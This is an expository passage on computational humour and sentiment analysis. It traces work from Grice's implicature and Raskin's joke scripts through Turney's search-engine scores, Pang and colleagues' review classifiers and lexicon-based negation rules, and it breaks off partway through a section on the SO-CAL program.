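# Can machines understand humour, innuendo and figurative language? Early sentiment analysis and what followed

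## What must a reader supply that the words do not state?

Sentiment analysis is the automatic identification of opinion or feeling in text, most often as positive, negative or neutral. It grew into a research field between about 1997 and 2013, as people posted large amounts of written opinion on review sites and discussion groups. Over the same years, other researchers built programs to recognise sarcasm, metaphor, jokes and sexual innuendo. These tasks are all difficult because people often mean something other than what their words state, and a reader must work out the meaning using knowledge that is not in the text. The early programs had little information beyond the words themselves. Today's language models have far more to draw on when they attempt the same tasks, but researchers still dispute how much the models understand when they succeed.

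The knowledge a reader must supply differs from case to case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor* cites Mae West's pun "Marriage is a great institution, but I'm not ready for an institution." A good dictionary contains most of what a reader needs to understand it. The reader must know that "institution" can mean an established custom or a place that confines people, and must notice that the word changes sense halfway through.

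A dictionary helps less with a double entendre, an expression that has both an innocent meaning and a second, usually sexual, meaning. Krikmann (2006), in *Contemporary Linguistic Theories of Humour*, repeats one about a village vicar whose wife has died. He writes to tell his bishop and adds, "Can you possibly send me a substitute for the weekend?" "Substitute" has the same dictionary sense in both readings. The reader must supply the facts that a bereaved vicar needs someone to take the Sunday service and that married couples share a bed. The reader must also notice that the note leaves open whether the substitute would replace the vicar or his wife.

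To recognise sarcasm, a reader may need to know a plain fact about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of a truck driver stuck in a blizzard who tells his dispatcher, "The weather's lovely." He could say the same words sincerely on a sunny day, so the reader has to know about the blizzard. The entry also discusses the metaphor "Iraq was Bush's Vietnam", which requires the reader to know some history and choose which part of it applies. The speaker may mean that the United States lost in Iraq as it had in Vietnam, or that its reasons for going to war were just as misguided.

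A film reviewer asks, "How could anyone sit through this movie?" Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, in *Thumbs up?* (2002), an early experiment in sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable, point out that the sentence contains no single word that is obviously negative. To recognise the criticism, a reader has to know that people stay to the end of films they enjoy and that the reviewer does not want an answer.

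### What is said and what is meant

Some of what a reader supplies is the connotation of individual words, the favourable or unfavourable associations a word has beyond its denotation, or literal meaning. "Thrifty" and "stingy" can denote the same habit with money, but only "thrifty" is a compliment. Words that look objective can also carry sentiment. Stony Brook University's *Connotation Lexicon* gives "cheesecake", "intelligence" and "human" as examples. A program can store connotations in a list, but it cannot store knowledge of a situation, such as the weather on a mountain pass, in the same way.

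The philosopher H. P. Grice (1913–1988) gave the standard account of meaning that depends on the occasion. Suppose Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." Barb has conveyed that she will not go without saying so. Grice called this an implicature, which is something a speaker means by saying something else. It is conversational when it depends on the context and not on the conventional meaning of the sentence. If Alan had asked what Barb was doing that day, the same reply would have meant only that she would be working.

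Grice's explanation starts from a Cooperative Principle, that speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. Its four maxims are to be truthful, as informative as necessary, relevant and clear. Alan assumes that Barb is cooperating, so he takes her remark about work to be relevant to his question. It is relevant if work will keep her from the party, so he concludes that she is not coming. Speakers can also break a maxim so openly that the hearer looks for another meaning. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy post by praising only his command of English and his regular attendance. Every evaluative word in the letter is favourable, so a program that counted favourable words would misclassify it as praise.

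Critics of Grice have found gaps in this reasoning, although it looks like a procedure that a programmer could write down. An obviously false remark can alert the hearer that the speaker means something else without revealing what. The driver in the blizzard might have been speaking metaphorically about the mood in the cab, and a dispatcher with no independent report of the weather might reasonably have taken him at his word. The reasoning also predicts implications that hearers don't draw. "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do, supposedly because a speaker who could have made the stronger claim would have made it. Yet "several athletes smoke" is also a stronger claim, and nobody hears "some" as denying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the derivation persuades because we already know which conclusion to expect. A program would have to get that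 knowledge from somewhere else.

Speakers can usually cancel a conversational implicature without contradicting themselves. Barb could have gone on, "But I might be able to leave early." Innuendo exploits this freedom. Pinker, Nowak and Lee, in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008), analyse a driver who wonders whether to bribe the officer who has stopped him. Suppose a share *q* of officers are honest, and let the bribe, the ticket and an arrest cost *c*₀, *c*₁ and *c*₂, in rising order. The driver's expected costs are then:

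- *c*₁ if he says nothing and takes the ticket;
- *qc*₂ + (1 − *q*)*c*₀ if he offers money outright, since an honest officer will arrest him;
- *qc*₁ + (1 − *q*)*c*₀ if he only hints that they might settle the matter here, since an honest officer will merely write the ticket.

If some officers are corrupt and others honest, hinting at a bribe costs less on average than offering one openly or staying silent. With invented figures of $50 for the bribe, $200 for the ticket, $5,000 for the arrest and half the force honest, silence costs $200, the open offer averages $2,525 and the hint averages $125. This result depends on the assumption that a corrupt officer will act on a hint too vague for an honest one to take to court. In the simplest version of the model, where both kinds of officer respond to directness in the same proportional way, hinting is never the best choice.

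Pinker and colleagues argue that a sexual invitation such as "Would you like to come up and see my etchings?" puts a relationship at stake. The indirect wording helps because the literal sentence suits two friends, and if the answer is no, both can go on as friends. But the speaker can't always deny the hidden message. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, argues that others can hold a speaker to it when every reasonable interpretation of the words includes it. A skilful speaker deliberately keeps an innocent reading plausible, so a program built to detect innuendo may not be able to identify it from the wording alone, and the people who label examples for the program have to guess at intentions too.

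### Two readings in one joke

Most theories of humour also depend on a second reading, but here the joke fails if the audience doesn't find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes incongruity theory as the dominant account in philosophy and psychology. It holds that we laugh at something that violates our mental patterns and expectations, and in a joke the incongruity is typically a clash between two readings. Some psychologists add that the pleasure lies in resolving the clash, as when the listener works out what has happened to "institution". Incongruity alone is not enough, since a violated expectation can also frighten or disgust. The novelist Arthur Koestler, in a 1964 book on creativity, found that scientific discovery and art bring together two frames of reference in the same way jokes do.

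In 1985, the linguist Victor Raskin turned the idea into a definition based on scripts. A script is stored knowledge about a word or a familiar situation, such as what normally happens on a visit to the doctor. Raskin proposed that a text carries a joke if it is fully or partly compatible with two different scripts and those scripts are opposed. The opposition may be between the real and the unreal, the expected and the abnormal or the possible and the impossible, and it often involves sex, money, death or similar matters.

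In Raskin's favourite example, a patient asks in a bronchial whisper, "Is the doctor at home?" The doctor's young and pretty wife whispers back, "No. Come right in." The opening calls up the script for a medical visit, and the man's whisper fits it because his chest is bad. But the doctor's absence should end the visit, so the wife's invitation makes no sense in this script, and neither does her whispering. The reader then looks for a situation in which a husband's absence is a reason to come in, and finds the script for a visit to a lover. Now the whispers suggest secrecy, and the wife's looks, which had seemed irrelevant, matter. The text fits both scripts at least in part, and only one of them is sexual.

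Raskin wanted the analysis to run on rules. He combined the dictionary senses of each word into a laborious paraphrase of each sentence. Krikmann shows that these rules can explain why the wife wants the patient to come in only by concluding that she has failed to grasp that he will not find the doctor there. Interpreting him as her lover takes trial and error and general knowledge of the world, which Krikmann compares to a *deus ex machina*. His account also describes well what the early programs lacked.

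The knowledge a reader must supply can be quite local. In a Russian joke from *The People's Laughter*, a man is choking in a restaurant and someone calls for a doctor. Someone else asks where a doctor would get the money to eat in restaurants. A reader who doesn't know how badly Russia pays its doctors will understand the words but miss the joke.

In 1991 Salvatore Attardo and Raskin extended the account into the general theory of verbal humour. It describes a joke by six "knowledge resources": its script opposition, its logical mechanism (the false logic that connects the scripts), its situation, its target, its narrative form and its wording. The theory ranks them, so two jokes with different script oppositions should seem less alike than two that differ only in wording. Willibald Ruch and colleagues tested this on 534 people and found the predicted order for the three lowest resources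 (wording, narrative form and target) but not for the three highest. Attardo and Raskin said that their scheme analyses finished jokes and does not explain how people produce them, so it gives a programmer a list of things to look for but no method of finding them.

### How programs sort texts, and how researchers score them

Most early systems avoided the problem of interpretation by sorting texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable, or joke and non-joke. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines this task, classification, as "assigning a category to an input". A classifier is a program that does this, usually after learning from labelled examples.

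The program works from features, which are properties of the text that it can count or check. Pang and colleagues give the word "still" and the word pair "really stinks" as examples. The program represents a document *d* as a list of counts, (*n*₁(*d*), …, *n*ₘ(*d*)), where *m* is the number of features and *n*ᵢ(*d*) is the number of times feature *i* occurs in *d*. When the features are single words, this list is called a bag of words. It records how often each word occurs but not the order, so "good acting, bad script" and "bad acting, good script" have the same bag of words.

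Researchers divide their labelled examples into training data, from which the classifier learns, and test data, which they hold back to measure how well it classifies new texts. They compare its score on the test data with a baseline, the score of a much simpler method. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, random guessing gives a baseline of 50%.

The plainest score is accuracy, the share of all items that the program classifies correctly. It can mislead when one category is rare. Imagine 1,000 sentences, 100 of them jokes, and a program that flags 80 sentences, 60 of them correctly. Three other measures describe the result better:

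- Precision, the share of flagged items that the program flags correctly, is 60 out of 80, or 75%.
- Recall, the share of the real jokes that it finds, is 60 out of 100, or 60%.
- The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ (0.75 + 0.60), or about 67%.

The program's accuracy is 94% because it also correctly leaves 880 ordinary sentences unflagged. But a program that flagged nothing as a joke would still reach 90%.

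A language model is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in passages from an enormous body of writing. Training adjusts its internal numbers whenever its predictions are poor. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and answer questions. Researchers can ask it about a joke without first giving it a list of features or a new set of labelled jokes, and it can reply in sentences, whereas a classifier returns only a category. They can therefore ask for much more than a label, but the answers are harder to mark.

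### Five things a machine might do with a joke

To detect the joke about the doctor's wife, a machine only has to classify it as a joke. A classifier could do that through a shortcut, a surface feature that gives the right answer without the ability being tested. If pretty wives appeared often in its training jokes and seldom in its ordinary sentences, the word "wife" might be enough. To locate the joke, the machine has to identify the words that create it, here the whispering and "Come right in". To explain it, the machine has to say that the wife is treating the caller as a lover, and why her husband's absence matters. Whether a correct explanation shows understanding is a separate question.

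A machine's judgement of how funny the joke is needs a different test. Researchers can compare its rating with people's ratings, but people disagree, so the target is usually their average. A machine could explain the joke perfectly and still rate it inaccurately, or predict the average rating without understanding what the wife was doing.

Being amused by a joke is different from detecting or explaining it. According to the philosopher Michael Clark, whose analysis the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, an amused person must perceive something as incongruous, enjoy perceiving it, and enjoy the incongruity at least partly for its own sake. Tests of detection and explanation measure at most the first condition. Even all three conditions may not be sufficient. Mike W. Martin objects that an audience can enjoy hearing Oedipus vow to punish a killer, who is Oedipus himself, without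 finding it funny.

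## How did the first sentiment programs tell praise from criticism?

A program that sorts reviews into favourable and unfavourable needs some evidence about which words express praise and which express criticism. One way to provide it is to write a list. In 2001 Richard Tong described a system that tracked opinion about films in online discussions by looking for phrases such as "great acting" and "uneven editing", which a person had entered and marked as positive or negative by hand. Turney pointed out in *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (2002) that a list made for films is no use for banks, so somebody has to write a new one for every subject. By then two other researchers had shown that a program could work out whether many words were positive or negative from the way people combine them.

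### Polarity from "and" and "but"

In 1997 Vasileios Hatzivassiloglou and Kathleen McKeown used the fact that people usually join two adjectives with "and" when both are favourable or both unfavourable, and with "but" when they differ. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with "fair and legitimate" and "corrupt and brutal", which sound natural, and "fair and brutal", which doesn't. "Fair but brutal" sounds natural too. The pattern can also separate words with similar meanings. A tax proposal can be "simple and well-received" or "simplistic but well-received", but "simplistic and well-received" sounds wrong.

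Their program first collected every pair of adjectives joined by a conjunction in a large body of text. It then decided whether the words in each pair had the same or opposite polarity by combining several kinds of evidence, which it had learned to weigh using labelled examples. This produced a network of adjectives connected by "same" or "different" links. Next the program split the adjectives into two groups so that most "same" links fell within a group and most "different" links ran between groups.

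At this stage the program had separated the positive adjectives from the negative ones but had not identified which group was which. Positive adjectives occur more often than negative ones, so Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown had the program label the group with the higher average frequency as positive. It classified between 78% and 92% of adjectives correctly, depending on how much training data it had.

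People agree closely on which words are positive and which are negative. Turney and Littman report in *Measuring Praise and Criticism* (2003) that Hatzivassiloglou and McKeown labelled 1,336 adjectives, then asked four other people to judge 500 of them independently. On average, the four thought 89% of the words deserved a positive or negative label. For those words, their labels matched the original ones 97% of the time.

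The program could work without a definition of "fair" because it counted how writers joined adjectives with "and" or "but", and those writers knew what the words meant. But it gave each adjective a single polarity, and the polarity of some adjectives depends on context. Turney's example is "unpredictable", which is a complaint about a car's steering and may be a compliment to a film's plot.

### Scoring phrases with a search engine

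Turney's answer was to score pairs of words, so that "unpredictable steering" and "unpredictable plot" could receive different values. His program needed no labelled reviews. It began by running a part-of-speech tagger, a program that marks each word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on, and then pulled out two-word phrases that fitted one of five patterns:

- an adjective followed by a noun ("low fees");
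- an adverb followed by an adjective ("very handy");
- two adjectives in a row;
- a noun followed by an adjective;
- an adverb followed by a verb ("inconveniently located").

In the three patterns that end in an adjective, the next word could not be a noun. The patterns also left out proper names, so that the name of a bank or film could not affect the score.

The second step was to measure whether each phrase keeps company with praise or with criticism. Turney used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two expressions occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

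PMI(*a*, *b*) = log₂ [ *p*(*a* and *b*) ÷ ( *p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*) ) ]

If the two are unrelated, the probability of finding both is the product of their separate probabilities, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A positive value means they appear together more often than chance would produce, and a negative value means less often. Turney used the term "semantic orientation" for the polarity and strength of a phrase, and defined it as the phrase's PMI with "excellent" minus its PMI with "poor". He chose those words because five-star rating systems commonly use them for the top and bottom of the scale.

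To estimate the probabilities he used AltaVista, a search engine that indexed about 350 million English web pages. It had a NEAR operator, which found pages where two expressions stood within ten words of each other. When one PMI is subtracted from the other, the frequency of the phrase itself cancels out, as does the total number of pages, and only four counts remain:

SO(phrase) = log₂ [ hits(phrase NEAR "excellent") × hits("poor") ÷ ( hits(phrase NEAR "poor") × hits("excellent") ) ]

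Suppose, with invented counts, that a phrase occurs near "excellent" on 80 pages and near "poor" on 10, and that "excellent" appears on 4 million pages altogether and "poor" on 2 million. The phrase had twice as many chances to appear near "excellent", so the fraction is half the raw ratio of eight to one: (80 × 2 million) ÷ (10 × 4 million) = 4. The score is log₂ 4 = 2. Turney added 0.01 to the counts to avoid dividing by zero, and skipped any phrase for which both nearby counts were below four. He also excluded pages from Epinions, the consumer site that supplied his test reviews, in case they influenced the result.

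The last step was simply to average the scores. If the average was above zero, the program classified the review as a recommendation.

In one of Turney's examples, the program took eleven phrases from a favourable review of Bank of America. He gives these scores in natural logarithms, which changes their size but not the review's classification. "Online service" received 2.780, meaning it was about 16 times as strongly associated with "excellent" as with "poor". "Low fees" received only 0.333, although a bank customer would surely count it as praise, and "inconveniently located" received −1.541. The average was positive, at 0.322, so the program correctly classified the review as favourable.

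It did so only because of two phrases, "online service" and "online experience". Without them, the other nine phrases average below zero. The scores for single phrases could also be erratic. "Direct deposit" scored 1.288 in this review, while "direct deposits" scored 5.771 in an unfavourable review of the same bank, though the plural is no more favourable. In the unfavourable review, "unethical practices" (−8.484) and "low funds" (−6.843) outweighed that score.

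Averaging over many phrases covers up a good deal of this noise. Turney tested the method on 410 Epinions reviews, each by a different author, of which 240 recommended their subject. Always guessing "recommended" would have been right 59% of the time. The program was right 74% of the time, and its average score for a review correlated with the number of stars the author gave (0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match). It did much better on some subjects than on others:

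| Subject | Reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 75 | 84% |
| Banks | 120 | 80% |
| Travel destinations | 95 | 71% |
| Films | 120 | 66% |

The film reviews covered *The Matrix* and *Pearl Harbor*. The program classified 26 of the 60 favourable reviews as unfavourable and 15 of the 60 unfavourable reviews as favourable. Turney suspected at first that good films contain unpleasant scenes and that describing them lowers a review's average score. One admirer of *The Matrix* loved how a character's slow speech made him seem "even more evil", and "more evil" scored −4.384. A viewer who gave *Pearl Harbor* five stars described a "sick feeling" at knowing what was coming, and that phrase scored −8.308.

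Adding a fixed bonus to every film review, to offset the unpleasant things that favourable reviews mention, didn't improve the accuracy, because unfavourable reviews mention pleasant things just as freely. One of them gained points for the phrase "blue skies", though it was describing Japanese warplanes swooping out of them. Turney concluded that a reviewer can dislike a film's elements, such as its characters and events, but admire the film as a whole, or the reverse. A holiday can also be bad despite good beaches, whereas a car with good parts is usually a good car. This may be why the program was only 64% accurate on reviews of Cancún.

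The following year Turney and Littman replaced "excellent" and "poor" with seven positive and seven negative words and tested the method on single words. It found the right polarity for 82.8% of 3,596 words, and its accuracy rose above 95% when it skipped mild words. They also averaged word scores over a few sentences from bank reviews. One reviewer recommended Bank of America only to people who like "the feeling of a stranger's warm, sweaty hands in your pockets". The strong positive score for "warm" outweighed the negative scores for "stranger's" and "sweaty", so the sentence scored 0.1535, higher than the 0.1414 for a sincere sentence that began "I love the local branch". Better word scores would not have fixed this, because "warm" is a favourable word in most contexts.

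### Learning from labelled film reviews

Programs could already sort documents by topic, for example separating sport from politics. In the same year as Turney's first paper, Pang and colleagues asked whether sorting by sentiment was the same kind of task, with "favourable" and "unfavourable" as the two topics, or whether it needed its own methods.

Pang and colleagues took their reviews from an internet newsgroup and kept only those with a star rating or numerical score, so that a program could extract the correct answers without anyone labelling the reviews by hand. They limited each reviewer to fewer than 20 reviews per category. This left 1,301 favourable and 752 unfavourable reviews by 144 people, from which they drew 700 of each at random. They then removed the ratings from the text. They divided the reviews into three equal parts, trained each classifier on two and tested it on the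 third, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Their scores are averages over the three rounds. Random guessing would be right half the time.

Before trying machine learning, "Thumbs up?" (2002) tested whether word lists chosen by people could separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Two graduate students in computer science each listed words they expected to find in the two kinds of review, and a simple program counted which kind of word occurred more often. The first student's list included "dazzling", "brilliant" and "phenomenal" as favourable words and "suck", "unwatchable" and "hideous" as unfavourable ones. It was right 58% of the time, and the second student's longer list was right 64% of the time.

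The words had suitable meanings, but most reviews did not contain them. The first list produced a tie in 75% of the reviews, usually because none of its words appeared, and the second in 39%. Pang and colleagues broke the ties in whichever way gave the students the best score.

They made a third list after a brief look at word counts in the reviews. It had seven entries on each side and reached 69% accuracy, with ties in only 16% of reviews. Its favourable entries included "still", and its unfavourable ones included the question mark and the exclamation mark. Few people would think of these entries unprompted, but they work because reviewers write "Still, though, it was worth seeing" and "What was the director thinking?" The 69% slightly overstates the list's accuracy, since the counts came partly from the reviews on which they tested it.

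In 2023 the blog Skeptric repeated the experiments of Pang and colleagues on a corrected version of their data and also tried a much longer word list, the *General Inquirer*, a sentiment lexicon from the 1960s with 1,915 positive and 2,291 negative words. Ties fell to 6%, but accuracy was only 63%, lower than with the fourteen-item list. Many of the lexicon's words are positive or negative in general but mean nothing in particular in a film review.

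### Three ways to weigh the words

The alternative was to have a program calculate from the training reviews how much weight to give each word. Pang and colleagues tried three standard methods for doing this.

Naive Bayes estimates how probable each category is, given the words of the review. For a category *c* and a review *d* made up of the words *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, with repeats included, it calculates:

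P(*c* | *d*) ∝ P(*c*) × P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*) × … × P(*w*ₖ | *c*)

P(*c*) is the share of training reviews in the category, here one half for each. P(*w* | *c*) is word *w*'s share of all the words in that category's training reviews. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The program picks the category with the larger product. It first adds one to every word count, because otherwise a single word that never occurred in the favourable training reviews would reduce the favourable product to zero.

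Suppose, again with invented figures, that "great" is three times as common in favourable reviews as in unfavourable ones, and that "bad" is four times as common in unfavourable ones. A review uses "great" twice and "bad" once, and its other words are neutral. The odds that it is favourable are 3 × 3 ÷ 4 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%.

The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another within each category, which they plainly aren't. "Special" and "effects", for example, tend to appear together, but naive Bayes counts them as two pieces of evidence when they are closer to one.

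Maximum entropy classification avoids this assumption. It gives every word a weight for each category. To classify a review, the program adds up the weights of its words for each category, raises *e* to each sum and scales the two results into probabilities that add up to 1. In training, it adjusts all the weights together until the model's averages for each word and category match those in the training reviews. Many sets of probabilities could meet that condition, so the method uses the most even one, which requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data. If two words always occur together, they can split one weight between them.

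A support vector machine treats each review as a point in a space with one dimension for every word, more than 16,000 in this case. It looks for a flat boundary that separates the favourable reviews from the unfavourable ones with the widest possible gap. Only the training reviews closest to the boundary, the "support vectors", determine where it lies. To classify a new review, the program checks which side of the boundary it falls on, without calculating probabilities.

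These methods have different theories behind them, but when the features are single words, they all add up a learned weight for each word. In naive Bayes, the weights are logarithms of ratios like the 3 and the 4 above. The students' lists worked the same way, but with every weight fixed at plus one, minus one or zero.

### What helped and what did not

Pang and colleagues ran the classifiers on eight sets of features. The figures are percentages of reviews classified correctly:

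| Features | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, by number of occurrences | 78.7 | not run | 72.8 |
| Single words, present or absent | 81.0 | 80.4 | **82.9** |
| Single words and word pairs | 80.6 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| Word pairs alone | 77.3 | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| Single words marked with part of speech | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.9 |
| Adjectives alone | 77.0 | 77.7 | 75.1 |
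| The 2,633 most frequent words | 80.3 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Single words marked with position | 81.0 | 80.1 | 81.6 |

Every entry in the table is higher than the 69% scored by the best word list. The highest, 82.9%, came from a support vector machine that recorded only whether each word occurred in the review, ignoring word order and frequency. One percentage point is 14 reviews, so many of the smaller differences mean little.

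Ignoring repetition raised the support vector machine's score by ten points. Earlier work on sorting texts by topic had found the opposite for naive Bayes. To explain the difference, Pang and colleagues suggested, without testing the idea, that a text keeps repeating the words that indicate its topic. In the invented review above, counting "great" once instead of twice reverses the verdict, changing the odds from 2.25 to 1 in favour to 4 to 3 against.

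The remaining experiments tried to give the programs some context, with discouraging results. Word pairs can capture expressions such as "really stinks". Adding them to single words changed almost nothing, and using them alone lowered accuracy by as much as 5.8 points. Marking parts of speech distinguishes the verb in "I love this movie" from the noun in "This is a love story". It raised the accuracy of naive Bayes by half a point but lowered that of the support vector machine by a full point. Since reviewers often sum up at the start or the end, Pang and colleagues also labelled each word by whether it came from the first quarter, middle half or last quarter of the review, but this did not help either.

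The first sentiment programs handled negation by adding a tag to every word between "not", "isn't" or a similar word and the next punctuation mark. In "this isn't a great movie", "great" becomes "NOT_great", which the program treats as a separate feature with its own weight. Removing the tags lowered accuracy very slightly on average. The tags could not mark words that came before the negation or after the punctuation mark. Researchers later developed better rules for negation and models of sentence structure.

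The poor result for adjectives is more surprising, because the earlier work had relied heavily on them and the students had listed almost nothing else. A classifier using 2,633 adjectives did worse than one using the 2,633 most frequent words of any kind. Jurafsky and Martin describe a later comparison of 900,000 restaurant reviews that suggests which other words are informative. One-star reviews contain more past-tense verbs, more uses of "we" and "us", and more mentions of managers and waiters, presumably because angry customers describe what happened to them. A program can use these words to predict the verdict even though none of them is critical in itself, as long as people keep complaining in the same way.

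Film reviews have patterns of that sort too. Skeptric found that favourable reviews in the 2002 data tended to be longer, and that guessing from length alone was right 54% of the time. Its rerun otherwise supported the original results. The best score rose to 84.4%, again from a support vector machine using the presence or absence of single words, and word pairs again added nothing. Negation tags did a little better this time, raising the scores of two of the classifiers by about one point and lowering that of naive Bayes by a fraction of a point.

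The rerun also turned up disputes about the correct labels. The corrected data had relabelled eleven reviews because a human reader disagreed with the existing label, and in some cases with the reviewer's own rating. One of them gave Woody Allen's *Celebrity* three stars out of four but spent much of its length on how far the director had declined. The corrected data lists it as unfavourable, which Skeptric thinks is a mistake.

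### Thwarted expectations

Pang and colleagues judged sentiment harder to classify than topic. Other researchers had reported that the same three methods, also using single words, could identify particular topics with at least 90% accuracy, even with more than two categories. Those figures come from other collections of documents, so the comparison is only suggestive. Pang and colleagues could not run a topic test on their own reviews, because the only obvious topic was the film and no film had more than 27 reviews.

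Their explanation is more convincing than the comparison, because they went back to the reviews to find it. Keywords usually reveal an article's topic, but reviewers often use many words of one polarity before reaching the opposite verdict. Pang and colleagues called this pattern "thwarted expectations". One reviewer begins, "This film should be brilliant." The reviewer says that the plot sounds great, the actors are first grade, the supporting cast is good, and Sylvester Stallone is trying to give a good performance, then concludes, "However, it can't hold up."

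By a generous count, the passage has five favourable expressions: "brilliant", "great", "first grade" and "good" twice. The only unfavourable one is "can't hold up", which contains no insulting word. A program that counts expressions would rate the review favourable by five to one, or by five to nothing if it works word by word. The word lists do no better. The students' first list matches only "brilliant", their second matches nothing and so gives a tie, and the list made from the data matches only "great".

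A human reader soon sees that the review is negative, because its praise is hedged. The film "should be" brilliant, which hints that it isn't. The plot only "sounds" great, and Stallone is only attempting a good performance. "However" then cancels any remaining expectation that the film is good. Negation tags can't capture these cues, since they would mark "hold" and "up" but leave "brilliant", two sentences earlier, unchanged.

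A classifier might learn that "should" leans slightly towards criticism, and the restaurant data suggests that it does. But the word would have the same weight in "you should see this film". A reader also uses "should" to reinterpret the word "brilliant", which a classifier can't do by adding up weights, because no choice of weights lets one word change the value of another.

A positive review can also contain many negative words. A second reviewer hates the Spice Girls, expects to despise their film, and calls it awful, terrible, a mess and "the ninth floor of hell", then admits, "But I loved it." In a third review, of *An American Werewolf in Paris*, the warmest words are for the actress Julie Delpy, whom the reviewer considers far too good for the film.

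Pang and colleagues thought that a program would need some analysis of how a text develops, or at least a way to tell which sentences are about the film itself. Picking out those sentences would help with the remarks about Delpy and about the Spice Girls as people. It would help less with the Stallone review, where every sentence is about the film or its cast. Even if a program set aside the plot and the actors, as Turney's distinction between elements and wholes suggests, it would still have to work out that "can't hold up" outweighs "should be brilliant".

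## How much context and connotation could sentiment analysis handle by the early 2010s?

The classifiers of 2002 gave each word a fixed weight, so "brilliant" counted as praise even after "should be". Over the next decade, researchers tried to make a word's value depend on the words around it. They also moved from whole reviews to sentences, phrases and tweets, where a program can't rely on many ordinary words to outweigh a few misleading ones.

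### When a positive word isn't praise

*Recognizing Contextual Polarity in Phrase-Level Sentiment Analysis* (Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann, 2005) distinguished a word's prior polarity, which it has out of context, from its contextual polarity, which it has in a particular phrase. In one example, the president of the National Environment Trust sees "no reason at all to believe" that polluters will become reasonable. "Trust", "reason" and "reasonable" all have positive prior polarity. But "Trust" is only part of a name, and the other two words help express a low opinion of the polluters.

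Annotators marked the contextual polarity of 15,991 expressions of opinion or feeling in 425 documents, mainly news. They judged each expression only after interpreting its whole sentence. For example, they labelled "have not succeeded, and will never succeed" as positive because the sentence was about a failed attempt to break the will of a "valiant people". Two annotators who worked separately on 447 expressions agreed on 82% of them.

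Wilson and colleagues then tested how well a word list could identify sentiment without context. Their lexicon had more than 8,000 words, and a simple program gave each one its prior polarity wherever it appeared. The program was right 48% of the time. By the counts they report, always answering "neutral" would have been right 61% of the time.

In about three-quarters of the errors, a positive or negative word from the list appeared in a phrase that was neutral in context, as "Trust" does. Only about 11% were reversals, where the program took a negative phrase for a positive one or the other way round. The program's main fault was finding opinions where there were none, although discussions of sentiment analysis focus mostly on negation and irony.

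Wilson and colleagues therefore split the task into two steps. The first step decided whether a listed word expressed positive or negative sentiment in context. It used 28 features, including the neighbouring words, the word's grammatical role, the topic of the document and the number of strongly opinionated words nearby. The second step labelled each word that passed as positive, negative, both or neutral. Its ten features included a negation among the previous four words and "shifters" such as "little", which makes "little threat" reassuring.

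The first step was 75.9% accurate and the second 65.7%, both slightly better than the simpler alternatives. A classifier based only on the word itself and its usual use in the training documents scored 73.6% on the first step and 61.7% on the second. The first step also missed 43% of the words that expressed sentiment, so the second step never processed them.

### How negative is "not excellent"?

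*Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (Taboada, Brooke and colleagues, 2011) describes a program with hand-written rules for context, the Semantic Orientation Calculator (SO-CAL). It used dictionaries of about 5,000 words. A native English speaker scored most of them from −5 to +5, and three other researchers reviewed the scores. "Masterpiece" scores +5, "delay" −1 and "monstrosity" −5.

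Intensifiers change a word's score by a percentage. "Very" adds 25%, "really" adds 15% and "somewhat" takes away 30%. The program applies the intensifier nearest to the word first. "Good" scores 3, so "really very good" scores 3 × 1.25 × 1.15, or about 4.3.

The obvious rule for negation is to reverse the sign. "Excellent" scores +5, so "not excellent" would score −5, the same as "atrocious". Most people would call a film that isn't excellent mediocre or even decent. SO-CAL instead shifts the score four points towards the opposite polarity, which gives 5 − 4 = +1. The two rules disagree about many phrases:

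| Phrase | Score before negation | After reversing the sign | After shifting by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| not excellent | +5 | −5 | +1 |
| not very good | +3.75 | −3.75 | −0.25 |
| not good | +3 | −3 | −1 |
| not acceptable | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| not sleazy | −3 | +3 | +1 |

Under the shift rule, "not sleazy" becomes faint praise, which is how people normally use it. Reversal makes it as complimentary as "good".

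The shift rule is closer to what people mean, but it hardly affected the results. Over 5,100 reviews, SO-CAL was 78.7% accurate with the shift and 78.4% with reversal, a difference of about 19 reviews. Taboada and colleagues also measured accuracy as they added one rule after another:

| Rules in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word scores alone | 66.0% |
| Adding negation | 68.4% |
| Adding intensifiers | 71.4% |
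| Ignoring words in hypothetical statements and questions | 72.7% |
| Increasing every negative score by half | 77.3% |
| Discounting repeated words | 78.7% |

Negation, intensifiers and hypotheticals together added 6.6 points. The largest single gain, 4.7 points, came from increasing the negative scores, a correction that does not depend on context. This correction helps because people prefer positive words even when they complain. The reviews contained almost twice as many positive words as negative ones.

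The rule for hypothetical statements partly handles thwarted expectations. SO-CAL ignores opinion words in a clause with a marker such as "should", "if" or "expect", so it would ignore "brilliant" in "This film should be brilliant". It would still count the reviewer's praise for the supporting cast. The rule also causes errors with rhetorical questions. One reviewer asks whether a writer can "get away with marketing this amateurish crap", and the question mark would make the program ignore the insult. Taboada and colleagues patched this by making the program count the opinion if a definite word such as "this" appears close to it, which suggests that the reviewer is talking about something real.

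### The same program on a different subject

By the time of the SO-CAL paper, classifiers trained on labelled film reviews had reached 87% and 90% accuracy on a standard collection of film reviews. SO-CAL, which used a hand-scored dictionary, reached 76%. But Taboada and colleagues report that the accuracy of trained classifiers falls almost to chance on a different kind of text.

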